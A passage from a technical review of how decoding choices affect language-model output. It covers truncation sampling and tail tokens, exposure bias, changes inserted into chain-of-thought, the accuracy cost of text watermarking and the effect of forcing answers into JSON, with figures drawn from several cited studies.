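But the bound is almost the same for a runner-up with a probability of 0.06 (1.88ε) as for a tail token with a probability of one in a million. The errors are also differences between two calculations of the same model, not between the model and real language. Li and colleagues' remedy is correspondingly mild. They exclude only tokens with less than about 2.3 millionths of the top token's probability, which keeps most of the tokens that ordinary truncation removes.

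### Can one rare token derail a text?

If a bad tail were just a weakness of early models, it should disappear in larger ones. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested this in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* by comparing two averages. A model's log loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of human text. Its entropy is the same average over text it generates. The two would be equal for a perfect model, and Cao and colleagues call any model "entropy calibrated" if they match. Holtzman and colleagues' perplexities of 22.73 and 12.38 make the same comparison on a different scale.

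Cao and colleagues begin with a deliberately simple model of derailment:

1. The model sees m tokens in training. The i-th most common token in the language has a probability proportional to 1/i^a, so a larger a means a thinner tail.
2. It counts how often it has seen each token, and generates text by drawing tokens in proportion to those counts.
3. If it ever produces a token that it saw exactly once, it derails. Every later token comes from a distribution with higher entropy.

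Let q be the chance of producing such a token at any one step. While q is small, the chance of having derailed by step t is about qt. The average excess entropy therefore grows steadily through the text, and the total excess grows with the square of the text's length, so even a small error per step can add up to a large one in a long document.

How fast q falls with more training data depends on the tail of the language. For large m, the expected value of q is proportional to

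m^(1/a − 1).

If a is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, and ten times as much data cuts q by more than half. If a is 1.1, the exponent is about −0.09, and the same increase cuts q by only 19 per cent. As a approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero. More data adds examples of tokens that were rare, but it also introduces new tokens that appear only once.

The tests covered four families of base models, from Pythia with 410 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. Each model continued 5,000 each of Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems, generating up to 1,024 tokens per sample. The value of a estimated from word frequencies was 0.918 for Wikipedia, 1.114 for stories and 1.5 for code. Under the simple model, the gap between entropy and log loss should therefore barely shrink with scale for prose and shrink moderately for code.

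The results were roughly as expected, with fitted exponents relating the gap to model size near −0.05 for text and −0.3 for code. At those rates, a model ten times larger has a gap about 11 per cent smaller in text and half as large in code. The exponents were about −0.13 for text and −0.35 for code in newer model families, compared with about 0 and −0.2 in older ones. Cao and colleagues suspect that changes in training data explain the improvement, and say that three datasets are too few to firmly establish the link between a and the scaling exponent.

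The gap also grew within each text. Log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly with each token, while the entropy of the models' own text kept rising. Samples with moderate entropy read well, but high-entropy ones were incoherent, such as a drinks menu offering "Kiwi tossed with autoimmune syrups".

Large models can write long, coherent answers, and Cao and colleagues attribute this to what developers do after pretraining. Instruction tuning and a lower temperature both reduced entropy but raised log loss. Human text became less predictable to the tuned model, so it gained stability but lost coverage. Some of the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. Llama 3 was an exception because its gap grew after tuning, which may reflect a problem with its tokenizer settings. Cao and colleagues also prove that a procedure could in theory remove the gap without raising log loss,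 by favouring tokens with more predictable continuations, but it would require far too much computation to run.

A tuned model with lower entropy puts more probability on its top choices, so banning the top choice would tend to leave less probability on the allowed outputs than it would in the base model.

The measurements are consistent with one rare token derailing a text, but entropy could also rise because many small errors build up. The simple model also conflates being rare in training with being unlikely in context. It treats tokens that appeared only once in training as the dangerous ones, whereas a veto may select a common word that is merely unlikely at that step. For example, "midnight" is unlikely after "Once upon a", but any model will have seen the word more than once. Testing whether models recover from such a word requires experiments that force it into the text.

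### Human writers use the tail too

The strongest evidence against dismissing the tail is that people use it when they write. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) used five open models to compute next-token probabilities at every position in 5,261 human texts from fiction, Wikipedia and news. They counted how often the writer's next token fell outside common cut-offs. Keeping only the 10 most likely tokens would have excluded 18 per cent of the writers' choices. Keeping the 50 most likely, or using top-p at 0.9, would have excluded about 8 per cent.

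The excluded tokens disproportionately carried meaning. In a separate analysis of three GPT-2 models, a limit of 10 tokens excluded 42 per cent of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12 per cent of those in function words, such as "the" and "of".

The share of human tokens that a cut-off excluded was also close to the share of probability it removed. The table gives averages over the five models from a second analysis, whose figures differ slightly from those of the first.

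| Cut-off | Probability removed | Human tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 likeliest tokens | 18% | 18.8% |
| 50 likeliest tokens | 8% | 8.1% |
| Top-p at 0.6 | 28% | 29.6% |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 8% | 8.8% |
| Top-p at 0.95 | 4% | 4.7% |
| Epsilon-sampling at 0.0003 | 4% | 4.2% |

If a model gives a group of tokens 8 per cent of the probability, and people choose from that group about 8 per cent of the time, the model's total for that group is roughly right. Where the two columns differ by more than rounding, people used the excluded tokens slightly more often than the models predicted. If hedging had put too much probability in the tail, one would expect people to have used them less often than predicted.

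However, a matching total does not prove calibration, as Garcés Arias and colleagues point out. The figures average over many positions, so a tail that is too heavy in one sentence can offset one that is too light in another. They also don't show how the models divided the 8 per cent. A model could spread it over thousands of absurd tokens, and people would still choose from the excluded group 8 per cent of the time. Some of the texts were probably in the models' training data, which would make the writers' choices look more predictable than they should.

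A finer check would have to test individual probabilities, but the lowest are hard to test because a token with a probability of one in a million should appear only about once in a million comparable positions. *Full-ECE* (2024) proposes a calibration measure that covers the probabilities of all tokens, because random sampling can draw any of them. The usual measure covers only the most likely token.

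*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests ways to estimate how often random inputs make a given token a model's top choice, when that probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton used small models with one to four layers. They found the true rates with about 4.3 billion samples each, then tried to estimate them with about 65,000 model calls. Plain sampling nearly always returned zero. Searching for inputs that favour the token, and correcting the estimate for that search, worked better, as did extrapolating from the model's internal activations. These results concern rare behaviour across many inputs, so they don't establish whether the low-probability tail at a single step is accurate.

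The result on human texts seems to contradict Holtzman and colleagues, who found that the tail was too probable in total, but the two studies gave the model different text. When a model scores a human text, it bases every prediction on a prefix that a person wrote, so an odd word that the model might have sampled can't affect later predictions. When a model generates text, its own words become part of the prefix, and an error that is negligible at one step can make later predictions worse. The tail can therefore have about the right total probability after human text and still contribute to a decline in generated text.

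The people in the study also chose their rare words for a reason. A writer picks "whelk" from far down the list because the sentence needs it, whereas a decoder sampling from the same region draws "whelk" or something absurd according to their probabilities. This is why truncation can improve text even though it removes words that people use. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*, describe a trade-off between precision and recall, in which the decoder can no longer write some good texts but more of what it writes is good. Truncation brought the models' distributions closer to the true one on several measures that emphasise precision.

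Truncating at a fixed probability floor, as epsilon-sampling does, excluded fewer of the tokens in human-written text than top-p did in Falcon2-11B. Epsilon-sampling excluded 6.2 per cent of them while keeping 39 candidates on average, whereas top-p at 0.9 excluded 10.1 per cent and kept 53 candidates. But any rule based on probability alone treats an apt rare word and an absurd one alike if their probabilities are equal.

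### The likeliest text can also be bad

The most probable text is often not the best, so low probability can't be the whole problem. When Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large always choose the most likely token, 74 per cent of the passages ended in a repeating loop. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and looks for the one with the highest overall probability, also produced loops. With 16 candidates, its output had a perplexity of 1.48, far below the 12.38 of human text, and 29 per cent of its passages ended in loops. Sampling from the full distribution produced nonsense, but only 0.2 per cent of its passages ended in loops.

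For most phrases that Holtzman and colleagues tested, each repetition in a loop made the next one more probable. Beam search with 64 or more candidates also failed in another way, because the most likely continuation was to stop immediately. Every added token multiplies the text's probability by a number below one, so an empty continuation can be more probable than any particular good one.

Text that a model rates as highly probable can be repetitive and poor, a problem often called the likelihood trap. Human writing rarely stays in a high-probability region for long, and Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. The worst loops come from early models, and newer ones are less prone to them. But in ratings that Garcés Arias and colleagues cite, texts from beam search, which favors high-probability sequences, still scored only 2.0 out of 5, against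 3.26 for human text. A veto can therefore improve a text by blocking the most likely token when that token would continue a loop.

### Telling a runner-up from a tail token

The human texts also show that good writing often departs from a model's most likely token. On average, the writer used a different token at about half of all positions. In roughly half of those cases the writer's token ranked second to fifth, and in only about one in nine did it rank below the hundredth. So a veto that moves a model from its first-ranked token to its second usually results in the kind of choice human writers often make. These are averages over all positions, though, and a departure may be less natural where the model gave its most likely token a probability of 0.99.

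Neither rank nor probability alone identifies a tail token. A word with a probability of 0.0005 may be one of many ordinary choices after "The", but after "My name" it is far less likely than "was" and more likely to be out of place. A token has to be compared with the others that remain after the veto, and the decoder's settings make a large difference to that comparison.

In the peaked step from the earlier table, banning the top token leaves the runner-up with 0.60 of the probability, a third token with 0.20 and the tail with 0.20. If the decoder then applies top-p at 0.95, the runner-up and the third token cover only 0.80, so the decoder admits tail tokens to make up the difference, and about 16 per cent of draws come from the tail. Min-p at 0.1, also applied after the ban, sets a floor of 0.06 and removes the whole tail, leaving the runner-up with 0.75 and the third token with 0.25.

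The order of truncation and veto also matters. If top-p runs before the veto, only the top token (0.90) and the runner-up (0.06) pass, and the veto then removes the top token, leaving the runner-up as the only choice. If min-p runs first, its floor is 0.09, so only the top token passes, and the veto leaves no token to sample.

A decoder can therefore often avoid the tail after a veto, as long as an acceptable runner-up remains. But a likely runner-up can still be false, and no cut-off would remove "Alfred" from the earlier example about *The Origin of Species*.

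## Does a forced word choice damage what the model writes next?

The last claim in the chain is that one bad token spoils what follows. The main theoretical reason to expect this is exposure bias. A model trained with teacher forcing learns to continue human text, but has to continue its own when it generates. If an odd word makes the next prediction worse, the next word may be odder still, and errors could build up. A veto could speed this up by adding words to the prefix that the model would rarely have chosen.

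### Do errors build up?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested whether a model's errors compound by varying the text it had to continue. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and had it continue real articles, its own earlier output, real articles with the words shuffled, and randomly chosen words. If errors compounded, the continuations of the model's own output should have been clearly worse than those of real articles, but they saw no noticeable difference. Shuffled articles still led to fairly good sentences, and even random words led to text with some grammatical structure.

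Their measurements agreed. When the model continued a prefix of 20 to 60 words, its quality scores were at most about 1 per cent higher if the prefix came from human text than if the model had written it, and the advantage did not grow with longer prefixes. Replacing 30 per cent of the words in a human prefix with random ones had a larger effect, lowering the score by about 10 per cent. But after a shuffled prefix, the loss shrank as the model wrote more, which He and colleagues call self-recovery.

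Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. Suppose a model makes an average error of ε per step when it follows human text. Over T steps, the total is Tε if no error affects later steps, but it can reach T²ε if early errors make every later step worse. To test which was closer, they had the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages for up to 512 tokens. They measured its error as the distance between its predictions and those of a GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia, which stood in for a perfect writer. The total error grew almost as fast as the square of the length.

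Perplexity on human text did not reflect this growth, because it measures only predictions that follow human words. Its correlation with the model's average error was 0.9997 after human text, but only 0.40 in the model's own text.

In the same experiment, however, passing over the most likely token did not in itself make errors build up faster, which gives little support to the worry about vetoes. When the decoder always took the most likely token, the total error was 61 per cent higher than it would have been if errors had not accumulated. Sampling from the full distribution cut the excess to 39 per cent, and sampling at a temperature of 1.2, which picks unlikely tokens more often, cut it to 25 per cent. Arora and colleagues suggest that some randomness stops the text from settling into the repetitive patterns that small models produce.

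The two papers disagree partly because they measured different things. Arora and colleagues followed texts for up to 512 tokens, while He and colleagues used prefixes of up to about 100 words. Cao and colleagues also found entropy rising over the 512-token range in much larger models. Arora and colleagues' error measure has no upper limit, so a few terrible predictions can dominate it. The Arora and He papers are both early work on small models, and neither tested the effect of forcing just one unlikely but sensible word into the text.

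### Changing one step of a chain of thought

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, came closer to that test. They used nine open-weight reasoning models, which write out their working (the chain of thought) before they answer, and chose 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had solved. They cut each model's working at one of five points, from 10 to 90 per cent of the way through, made one of seven changes, and let the model continue. A problem counted as recovered if at least five of eight continuations reached the right answer.

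Recovery often made the working much longer. The table shows the median change in length across the nine models, excluding the inserted text.

| Change | Length of the working |
|---|---|
| Add a correct step written by another model | +6% |
| Add a wrong step | +16% |
| Insert random characters into the last step | +18% |
| Add a false mathematical fact | +20% |
| Replace the last step with the start of unrelated reasoning | +35% |
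| Replace the last step with unrelated Wikipedia text | +158% |
| Reword all the working so far | −37% |

Individual models differed widely from the medians. Inserted Wikipedia text lengthened the working of some models by about 50 per cent and that of the smallest by over 600 per cent. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much as before even when the inserted step was correct, so for this model the interruption itself seems to have mattered more than the content.

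Most models recovered on nearly all problems, whatever the change. After one wrong step in a logic problem, eight of the models were still right 94 to 100 per cent of the time. After five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them, they were right 85 to 99 per cent of the time. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time after one wrong step and 46 per cent after five. Unrelated reasoning reduced recovery more when it came early. When it came 10 per cent of the way through a logic problem, adding the word "Wait" straight after it raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points on average, so at least a fifth of those problems must have failed without "Wait". Adding the word after a correct step from another model raised the rate by only 0.6 points.

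Recovery depended more on the ability of the model that continued than on the prefix. QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models tested, recovered on 97 per cent of problems when it continued the smallest model's working and on 99 per cent when it continued its own. The smallest model recovered on about two thirds of problems whether it continued its own working or QwQ-32B's.

These results don't transfer directly to vetoes, because an inserted error gives the model something to contradict, while a veto may only lead to an unlikely but valid word. After a false rule about multiplying by nine was inserted, for instance, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. If a veto blocked "Charles" and the model wrote "Alfred Russel Wallace" instead, nothing in that name would prompt a similar correction. A standing ban also stays in force while the model tries to recover,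 whereas von Recum and colleagues let the models continue freely. And a model that answers directly writes no intermediate steps in which it could correct a mistake.

The correct step from another model is the closest match to an unlikely but valid word, and it did little harm. Rewording kept the content of the working almost unchanged but caused the most consistent drop in accuracy on the mathematics problems. Von Recum and colleagues think that the paraphrases removed phrases of doubt, such as "let me check", and that the models then continued in the same confident style. About 15 per cent of sentences in ordinary working expressed doubt, compared with under 8 per cent after rewording. Inaccurate paraphrases may explain some of the loss, since a judging model rated 2 to 8 per cent of them as not equivalent to the originals. Still, the result suggests that many small, valid changes of wording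 can do more damage than one obvious mistake.

### Watermarks as a partial ban

A text watermark makes many small changes of this kind, leaving a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that lets software recognise the text later. It is also the closest thing to a controlled test of vetoes, because it picks the tokens to discourage at random, regardless of their meaning.

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed a rule that many later methods build on. Before each step, the decoder uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. In the hard version, the lists are equal in size and a mask forbids every red token. Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the red tokens in a text. A human writer uses red tokens about half the time, so the chance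 of writing 16 tokens without one is 1 in 65,536.

The hard rule does the most damage where the model is nearly certain. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but half of all possible red lists contain it. At the peaked step in the earlier table, a red list that includes the top token leaves at most 0.10 of the probability. But where thousands of tokens are about equally likely, a red list leaves close to half of the probability and plenty of good words.

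Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend a soft version, which adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token. With δ at 2, a common setting, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of about 7.4. The effect depends on how certain the model was:

- If a red token has a probability of 0.999 and all the others are green, it keeps 0.993.
- If a red token has 0.60 and a green runner-up has 0.40, the runner-up rises to 0.83.
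- If a thousand tokens are equally likely, the watermark mostly picks green ones, which the model rated just as highly as the red ones.

The watermark therefore does little damage when entropy is very low, because it can hardly change the choice, or very high, because the change hardly matters. It does the most damage in between, where the model has a few likely candidates. Changing a date at such a step may do harm, even if changing an adjective would not.

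In a small trivia test by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the soft watermark lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 37.4 to 33.6 per cent for FLAN-UL2 and from 29.6 to 25.9 per cent for BLOOMZ. The decoder always took the token with the highest score, and δ was 2, so a green token could overtake the top token only if it already had at least 13.5 per cent of the top token's probability. Every such token would have survived min-p truncation at 0.1. So in each answer that the watermark spoiled, the first token it substituted was fairly likely compared with the top token, and did not come from the low-probability tail.

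### Wrong answers with the right passage in view

In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether watermarking reduces a model's accuracy when it doesn't have to remember the answer. They put a Wikipedia passage containing the answer in the prompt and asked for particular numbers, dates, names or descriptions from it. For each of 1,000 questions, they compared an answer without a watermark to one with it, using the same passage, question, sampling settings and schedule of random seeds. Their main measure is the net loss of accuracy, which is the share of answers that changed from right to wrong minus the share that changed from wrong to right.

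Ye and colleagues tested six methods. KGW is Kirchenbauer and colleagues' soft rule, and SWEET is a variant that skips the rule at low-entropy steps. DiPmark reweights tokens but preserves the model's probabilities on average. GumbelSoft and Gumbel-Max use secret random numbers to choose each token, and SynthID-style watermarking runs a tournament between candidate tokens. To compare the methods fairly, they adjusted each one until a detector caught the same share of watermarked texts while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of unwatermarked ones. The table gives the net loss for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, when the detector caught 90 per cent of watermarked texts.

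| Method | No repair | Token repair | Token and attention repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 12.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| SWEET | 15.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| DiPmark | 6.8 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| GumbelSoft | 8.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| SynthID-style | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Gumbel-Max | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

All six methods lowered accuracy, and the results for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B were similar. The loss depended heavily on the watermark's strength. With KGW on Llama, accuracy fell by 2.1 points when the detector caught half the texts and by 22.3 points when it caught 98 per cent.

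Each of the two repairs addresses a different way a watermark can cause an error. First, the watermark can directly favour a wrong token, such as "21" instead of "12" when the passage gives a date as May 12. The token repair switches the watermark off for tokens that belong to names, numbers and other facts in the passage.

The other way is through the prefix. Ye and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins "The session is on" instead of "The meeting is on". Both openings are good English, but the changed wording may weaken the link to the passage and reduce the correct date's lead over other candidates. Attention is how a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, and the attention repair addresses this problem by raising the weight on the passage tokens that contain the facts.

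Ye and colleagues isolated the effect of the prefix by watermarking only the ordinary words and leaving the facts unwatermarked. Attention to the relevant part of the passage still fell as the watermark in the earlier text grew stronger. They also asked the same question first, second or third in a series. Attention to the evidence was lower when the question came later in watermarked text, but the question's position made much less difference without a watermark.

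The errors followed the same pattern. The share that the token repair removed stayed roughly constant through an answer, while the share that remained grew and was the larger of the two after about 70 generated tokens. This is good evidence that altered prefixes can harm later text even when each altered word is acceptable.

Together, the repairs removed about 90 per cent of the added errors at this detection level. Ye and colleagues readjusted the watermark after each repair to keep it equally detectable, so the improvement did not come from a weaker watermark. With KGW at 98 per cent detection, however, a loss of 6.3 points remained after both repairs.

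The two causes can combine, so the drop from 12.9 to 2.4 points does not mean that direct changes caused four fifths of KGW's errors. Suppose the correct date leads by 3 logits, the altered prefix reduces the lead to 1, and the watermark then adds 2 to the wrong date. Removing either effect would prevent the error, but Ye and colleagues applied the token repair first, so the error is counted as a direct change. The attention repair may also do more than undo the drift, since drawing attention to the right sentence could help a model without a watermark too.

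The size of the losses is harder to generalise because, in both conditions, the decoder used a repetition penalty and banned repeated sequences of three tokens. If the ban covered the passage as well as the answer, it would have hindered exact copying even without a watermark and so made correct answers easier to overturn.

### Fluent but false

Many of the errors read well. In one example, the passage names the case *Doe v. Smith*, but the answer with a SynthID-style watermark calls it *Doe v. Smithson*. The false answer has a perplexity of 3.31, lower than the correct answer's 4.17. In another example, a patient's lowest overnight glucose reading changes from 78 to "around 73". Such errors are runner-up damage. The wrong name or number fits the sentence, so a reader can catch it only by checking the passage.

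Perplexity is a poor way to find these errors. When Ye and colleagues calculated it for individual tokens, the values for correct and incorrect facts overlapped heavily. They also combined the KGW watermark with DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts the predictions of a model's layers. Average perplexity fell from 12.98 to 2.84, close to the 1.45 of text without a watermark, but the net loss of accuracy fell only from 12.9 to 9.6 points.

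Some of the damage was garbled text. Under a strong watermark, one answer contained "glucrose" and "milligrm/dltrange", which look much more like the result of sampling low-probability tokens. The decoder excluded such tokens with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 40, but if it did so after applying the watermark, an unlikely token that the watermark had boosted could still have passed. The two repairs recovered only part of the answer after such a garbled prefix.

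Medical text shows a similar gap between fluency and accuracy. In *Factuality Beyond Coherence*, Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues (2025) tested watermarks on medical models in text completion, question answering and summaries of patients' queries. GPT-4o rated the results for coherence, relevance and factual accuracy, and six people, including medical practitioners, rated a sample of the answers. Factual accuracy often fell more than coherence. When Meditron-7B answered questions, the KGW watermark raised perplexity only from 8.7 to 11.9.

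Hastuti and colleagues attribute much of the damage to low-entropy tokens, such as the names of diseases, which are highly predictable and have few suitable substitutes. Ye and colleagues' results suggest a different cause. SWEET doesn't watermark low-entropy steps, yet it had the largest loss of the six methods, and many of the factual tokens had entropy above its threshold. This fits the arithmetic of the soft rule, in which the watermark has the most influence when several candidates are plausible. SWEET may also have needed a stronger bias at the remaining steps to be as detectable as the other methods.

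### Watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities

DiPmark and Gumbel-Max lowered accuracy by 6.8 and 3.7 points respectively, which is hard to explain with the tail hypothesis. Both are distribution-preserving watermarks, designed so that each token appears with exactly the model's own probability when averaged over all possible secret keys. Tail tokens should therefore be no more common than in ordinary sampling.

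Ye and colleagues say that even when the watermark keeps probabilities right on average, it changes individual choices, so a particular answer can depart from the few word sequences that state an exact fact correctly. That doesn't explain why answers get worse overall. If a watermark preserved the probabilities of whole answers, changes from wrong to right should be as common, on average, as changes from right to wrong. With another method of this type, Unbiased Watermark, 7.1 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong and only 3.5 per cent from wrong to right. A difference that large across 1,000 pairs of answers is unlikely to be due to chance.

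The methods probably did not preserve the model's probabilities in practice. They are guaranteed to do so only on average over keys, and a single key can repeatedly favour the same tokens after the same words. The adjustments for detectability may also have changed the probabilities, since the loss from Gumbel-Max rose from 0.6 to 5.5 points as the detection rate went from 50 to 98 per cent. In Hastuti and colleagues' question-answering test with Meditron-7B, EXP-edit, which they class as distortion-free, raised perplexity from 8.7 to 24.3. Sampling that preserved the model's probabilities should have left average perplexity about the same.

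If the probabilities stayed intact, a push into the tail cannot explain the lost accuracy. Otherwise, the loss could come from runners-up, the tail or both. Repeating the paired test with many different keys and recording each chosen token's original probability would help separate these possibilities.

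## Do required output formats make answers worse?

A required format blocks particular tokens, whereas a watermark discourages randomly chosen ones throughout a text. The format often blocks tokens most heavily at the start, where a model asked a question would normally begin a sentence.

### From "The answer is" to an opening brace

In the earlier algebra problem, 3(2x − 1) = 81, the JSON format fixes every token before the answer. The feasible mass is close to zero at the start, where the model would have written a word such as "Ok" or "The" instead of a brace. At the answer, 14 and 27 are both legal, so renormalising can't move 27 ahead of 14.

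Reddy and colleagues found that, at that point, the model gave its wrong answer, 27, a probability of 0.46 and spread the rest over candidates such as 6, 28 and 84. A probability of 0.46 is far from the tail, so the damage must have happened earlier, through the forced opening or the missing working. When the model wrote a free draft first, 14 had a probability of almost 1, but the draft already contained 14, so the model had little to do except copy it.

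### Eleven models with and without JSON

Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested eleven open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, five of them base models and six instruction-tuned. In one test, SQuAD, the model answers a question about a passage it is given. The table gives the percentage of outputs that contained the right answer. In the last column, the mask enforced JSON, but the prompt was the one for ordinary text, which doesn't mention the format.

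| Model | Ordinary text | JSON | JSON, not mentioned in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, base | 42.5 | 59.6 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek, base | 75.9 | 53.3 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, base | 75.4 | 58.1 | 12.1 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 64.7 | 71.5 | 4.6 |
| OLMo-7B, base | 72.0 | 38.0 | 14.8 |
| Llama3-8B, tuned | 75.1 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek, tuned | 68.2 | 56.9 | 53.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, tuned | 67.6 | 57.2 | 57.3 |
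| Mistral-7B, tuned | 81.1 | 73.7 | 70.9 |
| OLMo-7B, tuned | 59.4 | 50.6 | 17.4 |
| Phi-3, tuned | 72.8 | 63.2 | 70.0 |

All six tuned models did worse when answering in JSON. On SQuAD, two of the five base models, Llama3 and Mistral, did better in JSON and the other three lost between 17 and 34 points, although Schall and de Melo say that base models often benefit from it. The scoring probably favours ordinary text a little, because an output counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, and a long, rambling reply is more likely to contain that answer than a short JSON field.

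The mask was the same in the last two columns, so the fall in Mistral's base model from 71.5 to 4.6 per cent can't be due to the mask alone. Examples of JSON in the prompt make braces and field names likely. Without those examples, a base model has to continue from an opening that its context did not make likely. This fits the claim that an unlikely prefix makes what follows worse, although Schall and de Melo did not measure feasible mass. They also found that adding up to nine examples to the prompt raised scores steeply in JSON but only modestly in ordinary text.

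Most of the tuned models performed adequately even when the prompt didn't mention the format. Adding the mask to the ordinary prompt lowered Phi-3's score by 2.8 points, and also asking for JSON lowered it by another 6.8. For Mistral's tuned model, the mask lowered the score by 10.2 points, and asking for JSON then raised it by 2.8.

The other tests don't show a consistent loss:

- IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions, including some about punctuation and layout. Llama's tuned model obeyed 84.1 per cent in ordinary text and 52.6 per cent in JSON. But JSON's own punctuation and layout can break such an instruction, however good the text inside it.
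- On MMLU, Schall and de Melo compared the probabilities of the answer options after the opening of a JSON object, so no mask blocked anything. Most scores barely moved, but Phi-3 fell from 67.4 to 55.4 per cent and Llama's tuned model from 54.4 to 41.0.
- FActScore measures the share of true statements in a biography. JSON raised it for eight of the eleven models, including Phi-3, from 28.7 to 35.4 per cent.

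Brevity may explain some of the higher factual scores, since a shorter answer can leave out less certain claims. Llama's tuned model made about 45 statements per biography in JSON and 103 in ordinary text. But DeepSeek-Coder's tuned model made just over 30 in both formats, and its score still rose from 19.5 per cent in text to 30.2 per cent in JSON. A harder version of the test also required the person's birth year, birthplace and occupation. On that version, five of the six tuned models were more accurate in JSON and all five base models were less accurate, the reverse of the split that Schall and de Melo describe.

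### Did the wrong answers come from the tail?

Schall and de Melo explain the losses much as the tail hypothesis would. They took SQuAD questions that a model answered correctly in ordinary text but wrongly in JSON, and found that the answer's first token had a lower probability in the JSON output. They conclude that the mask blocks natural phrases the model would otherwise be likely to use and forces it into lower-probability alternatives.

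Their sample can't establish this. It includes only wrong JSON answers, and a model is often less sure of its wrong answers in any format. The comparison also needs questions the model got right in JSON, including those it got right only in JSON. The average probabilities in both formats were between about 54 and 93 per cent, which is typical of leading candidates. The mask has little to block at the token they measured, because the answer field accepts almost any text, so the lower confidence there more likely comes from the prefix or the prompt.

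One of their examples is plainly a runner-up error. A passage about steam engines describes the usual solution as lengthening a valve's rubbing surfaces, which keeps the exhaust side open for longer. Asked how this solution works, Llama 3.1 correctly described the lengthening when it answered in ordinary text, but in JSON it copied the clause about the exhaust. That clause is fluent and comes from the right sentence, but it doesn't answer the question.

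### Writing a draft first

If an unlikely prefix makes answers worse, making the format more likely before the mask applies should fix the problem. Reddy and colleagues tried this with draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first answers freely, then writes the structured answer under the mask with that draft in its context.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the score of a 1-billion-parameter model rose from 15.2 to 39.0 per cent. The average across six models and four sets of problems rose from 32.9 to 43.5 per cent. The extra pass made a full run with a 7-billion-parameter model only 13 per cent longer.

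Reddy and colleagues also tested the effects of the prompt and the mask separately on MATH500, a set of 500 harder maths problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model size | Plain prompt | Prompt asks for JSON | Prompt and mask | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
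| 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Asking for JSON lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points, and the mask then lowered it by another 9 to 28. The comparison isn't quite even, because the first two columns count correct answers in any form, but the scores in the last two are identical to those in the main results, where an answer also had to be valid JSON. In a separate run, between 2 and 9 per cent of the masked outputs were invalid, so the validity requirement can't account for most of the loss.

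Reddy and colleagues conclude that masking makes answers worse when the model gives the allowed tokens little total probability, because the mask renormalises those probabilities. The draft could also have helped simply by giving the model room to reason.

Two details of their experiments count against that. The format for the maths problems had a "steps" field before the answer, so the masked model could write out its working inside the JSON. The draft also helped when both methods had the same total number of tokens. At 900 tokens, the 1B model scored 15.8 per cent with a draft and 6.4 per cent without one.

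Other results suggest that reasoning in the draft does much of the work:

- A draft of at most 256 tokens raised the 8B model's score only from 28.6 to 29.2 per cent. With 1,024 tokens it reached 34.8. If the draft mainly made the format likelier, a short one should have achieved more.
- The second pass almost never corrected a wrong draft. In the four models tested, it turned between 0.2 and 3.3 per cent of wrong drafts into correct answers, and kept between 73 and 84 per cent of the correct ones.
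- When the model wrote five drafts, choosing the one with the highest feasible mass gave the 3B model 47.0 per cent. Taking a majority vote gave 50.0.

Feasible mass rose with a draft in every model. Across individual drafts, its correlation with correctness was 0.71, but that could be because easy problems produce both clear drafts and right answers. Across the six models, those with larger gains in feasible mass tended to have smaller gains in accuracy, although Reddy and colleagues state the opposite. The 1B model had by far the largest gain in feasible mass, from 0.46 to 0.82, and one of the two smallest gains in accuracy, 6 points. The 3B model's feasible mass rose only from 0.70 to 0.74, but its accuracy rose 11 points.

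Their best attempt to separate the explanations used a 1.5B model trained to reason at length before it answers. It scored 63.2 per cent with an unstructured answer and 51.2 per cent when a mask restricted only the final answer. The model could reason freely in both cases, so a lack of room to reason can't explain the 12-point loss. When a different 1.5B model converted the reasoning model's drafts into JSON under the same kind of mask, the score was 62.6 per cent. A mask therefore need not lower the score once the reasoning is done, and the reasoning model may just have been bad at writing JSON.

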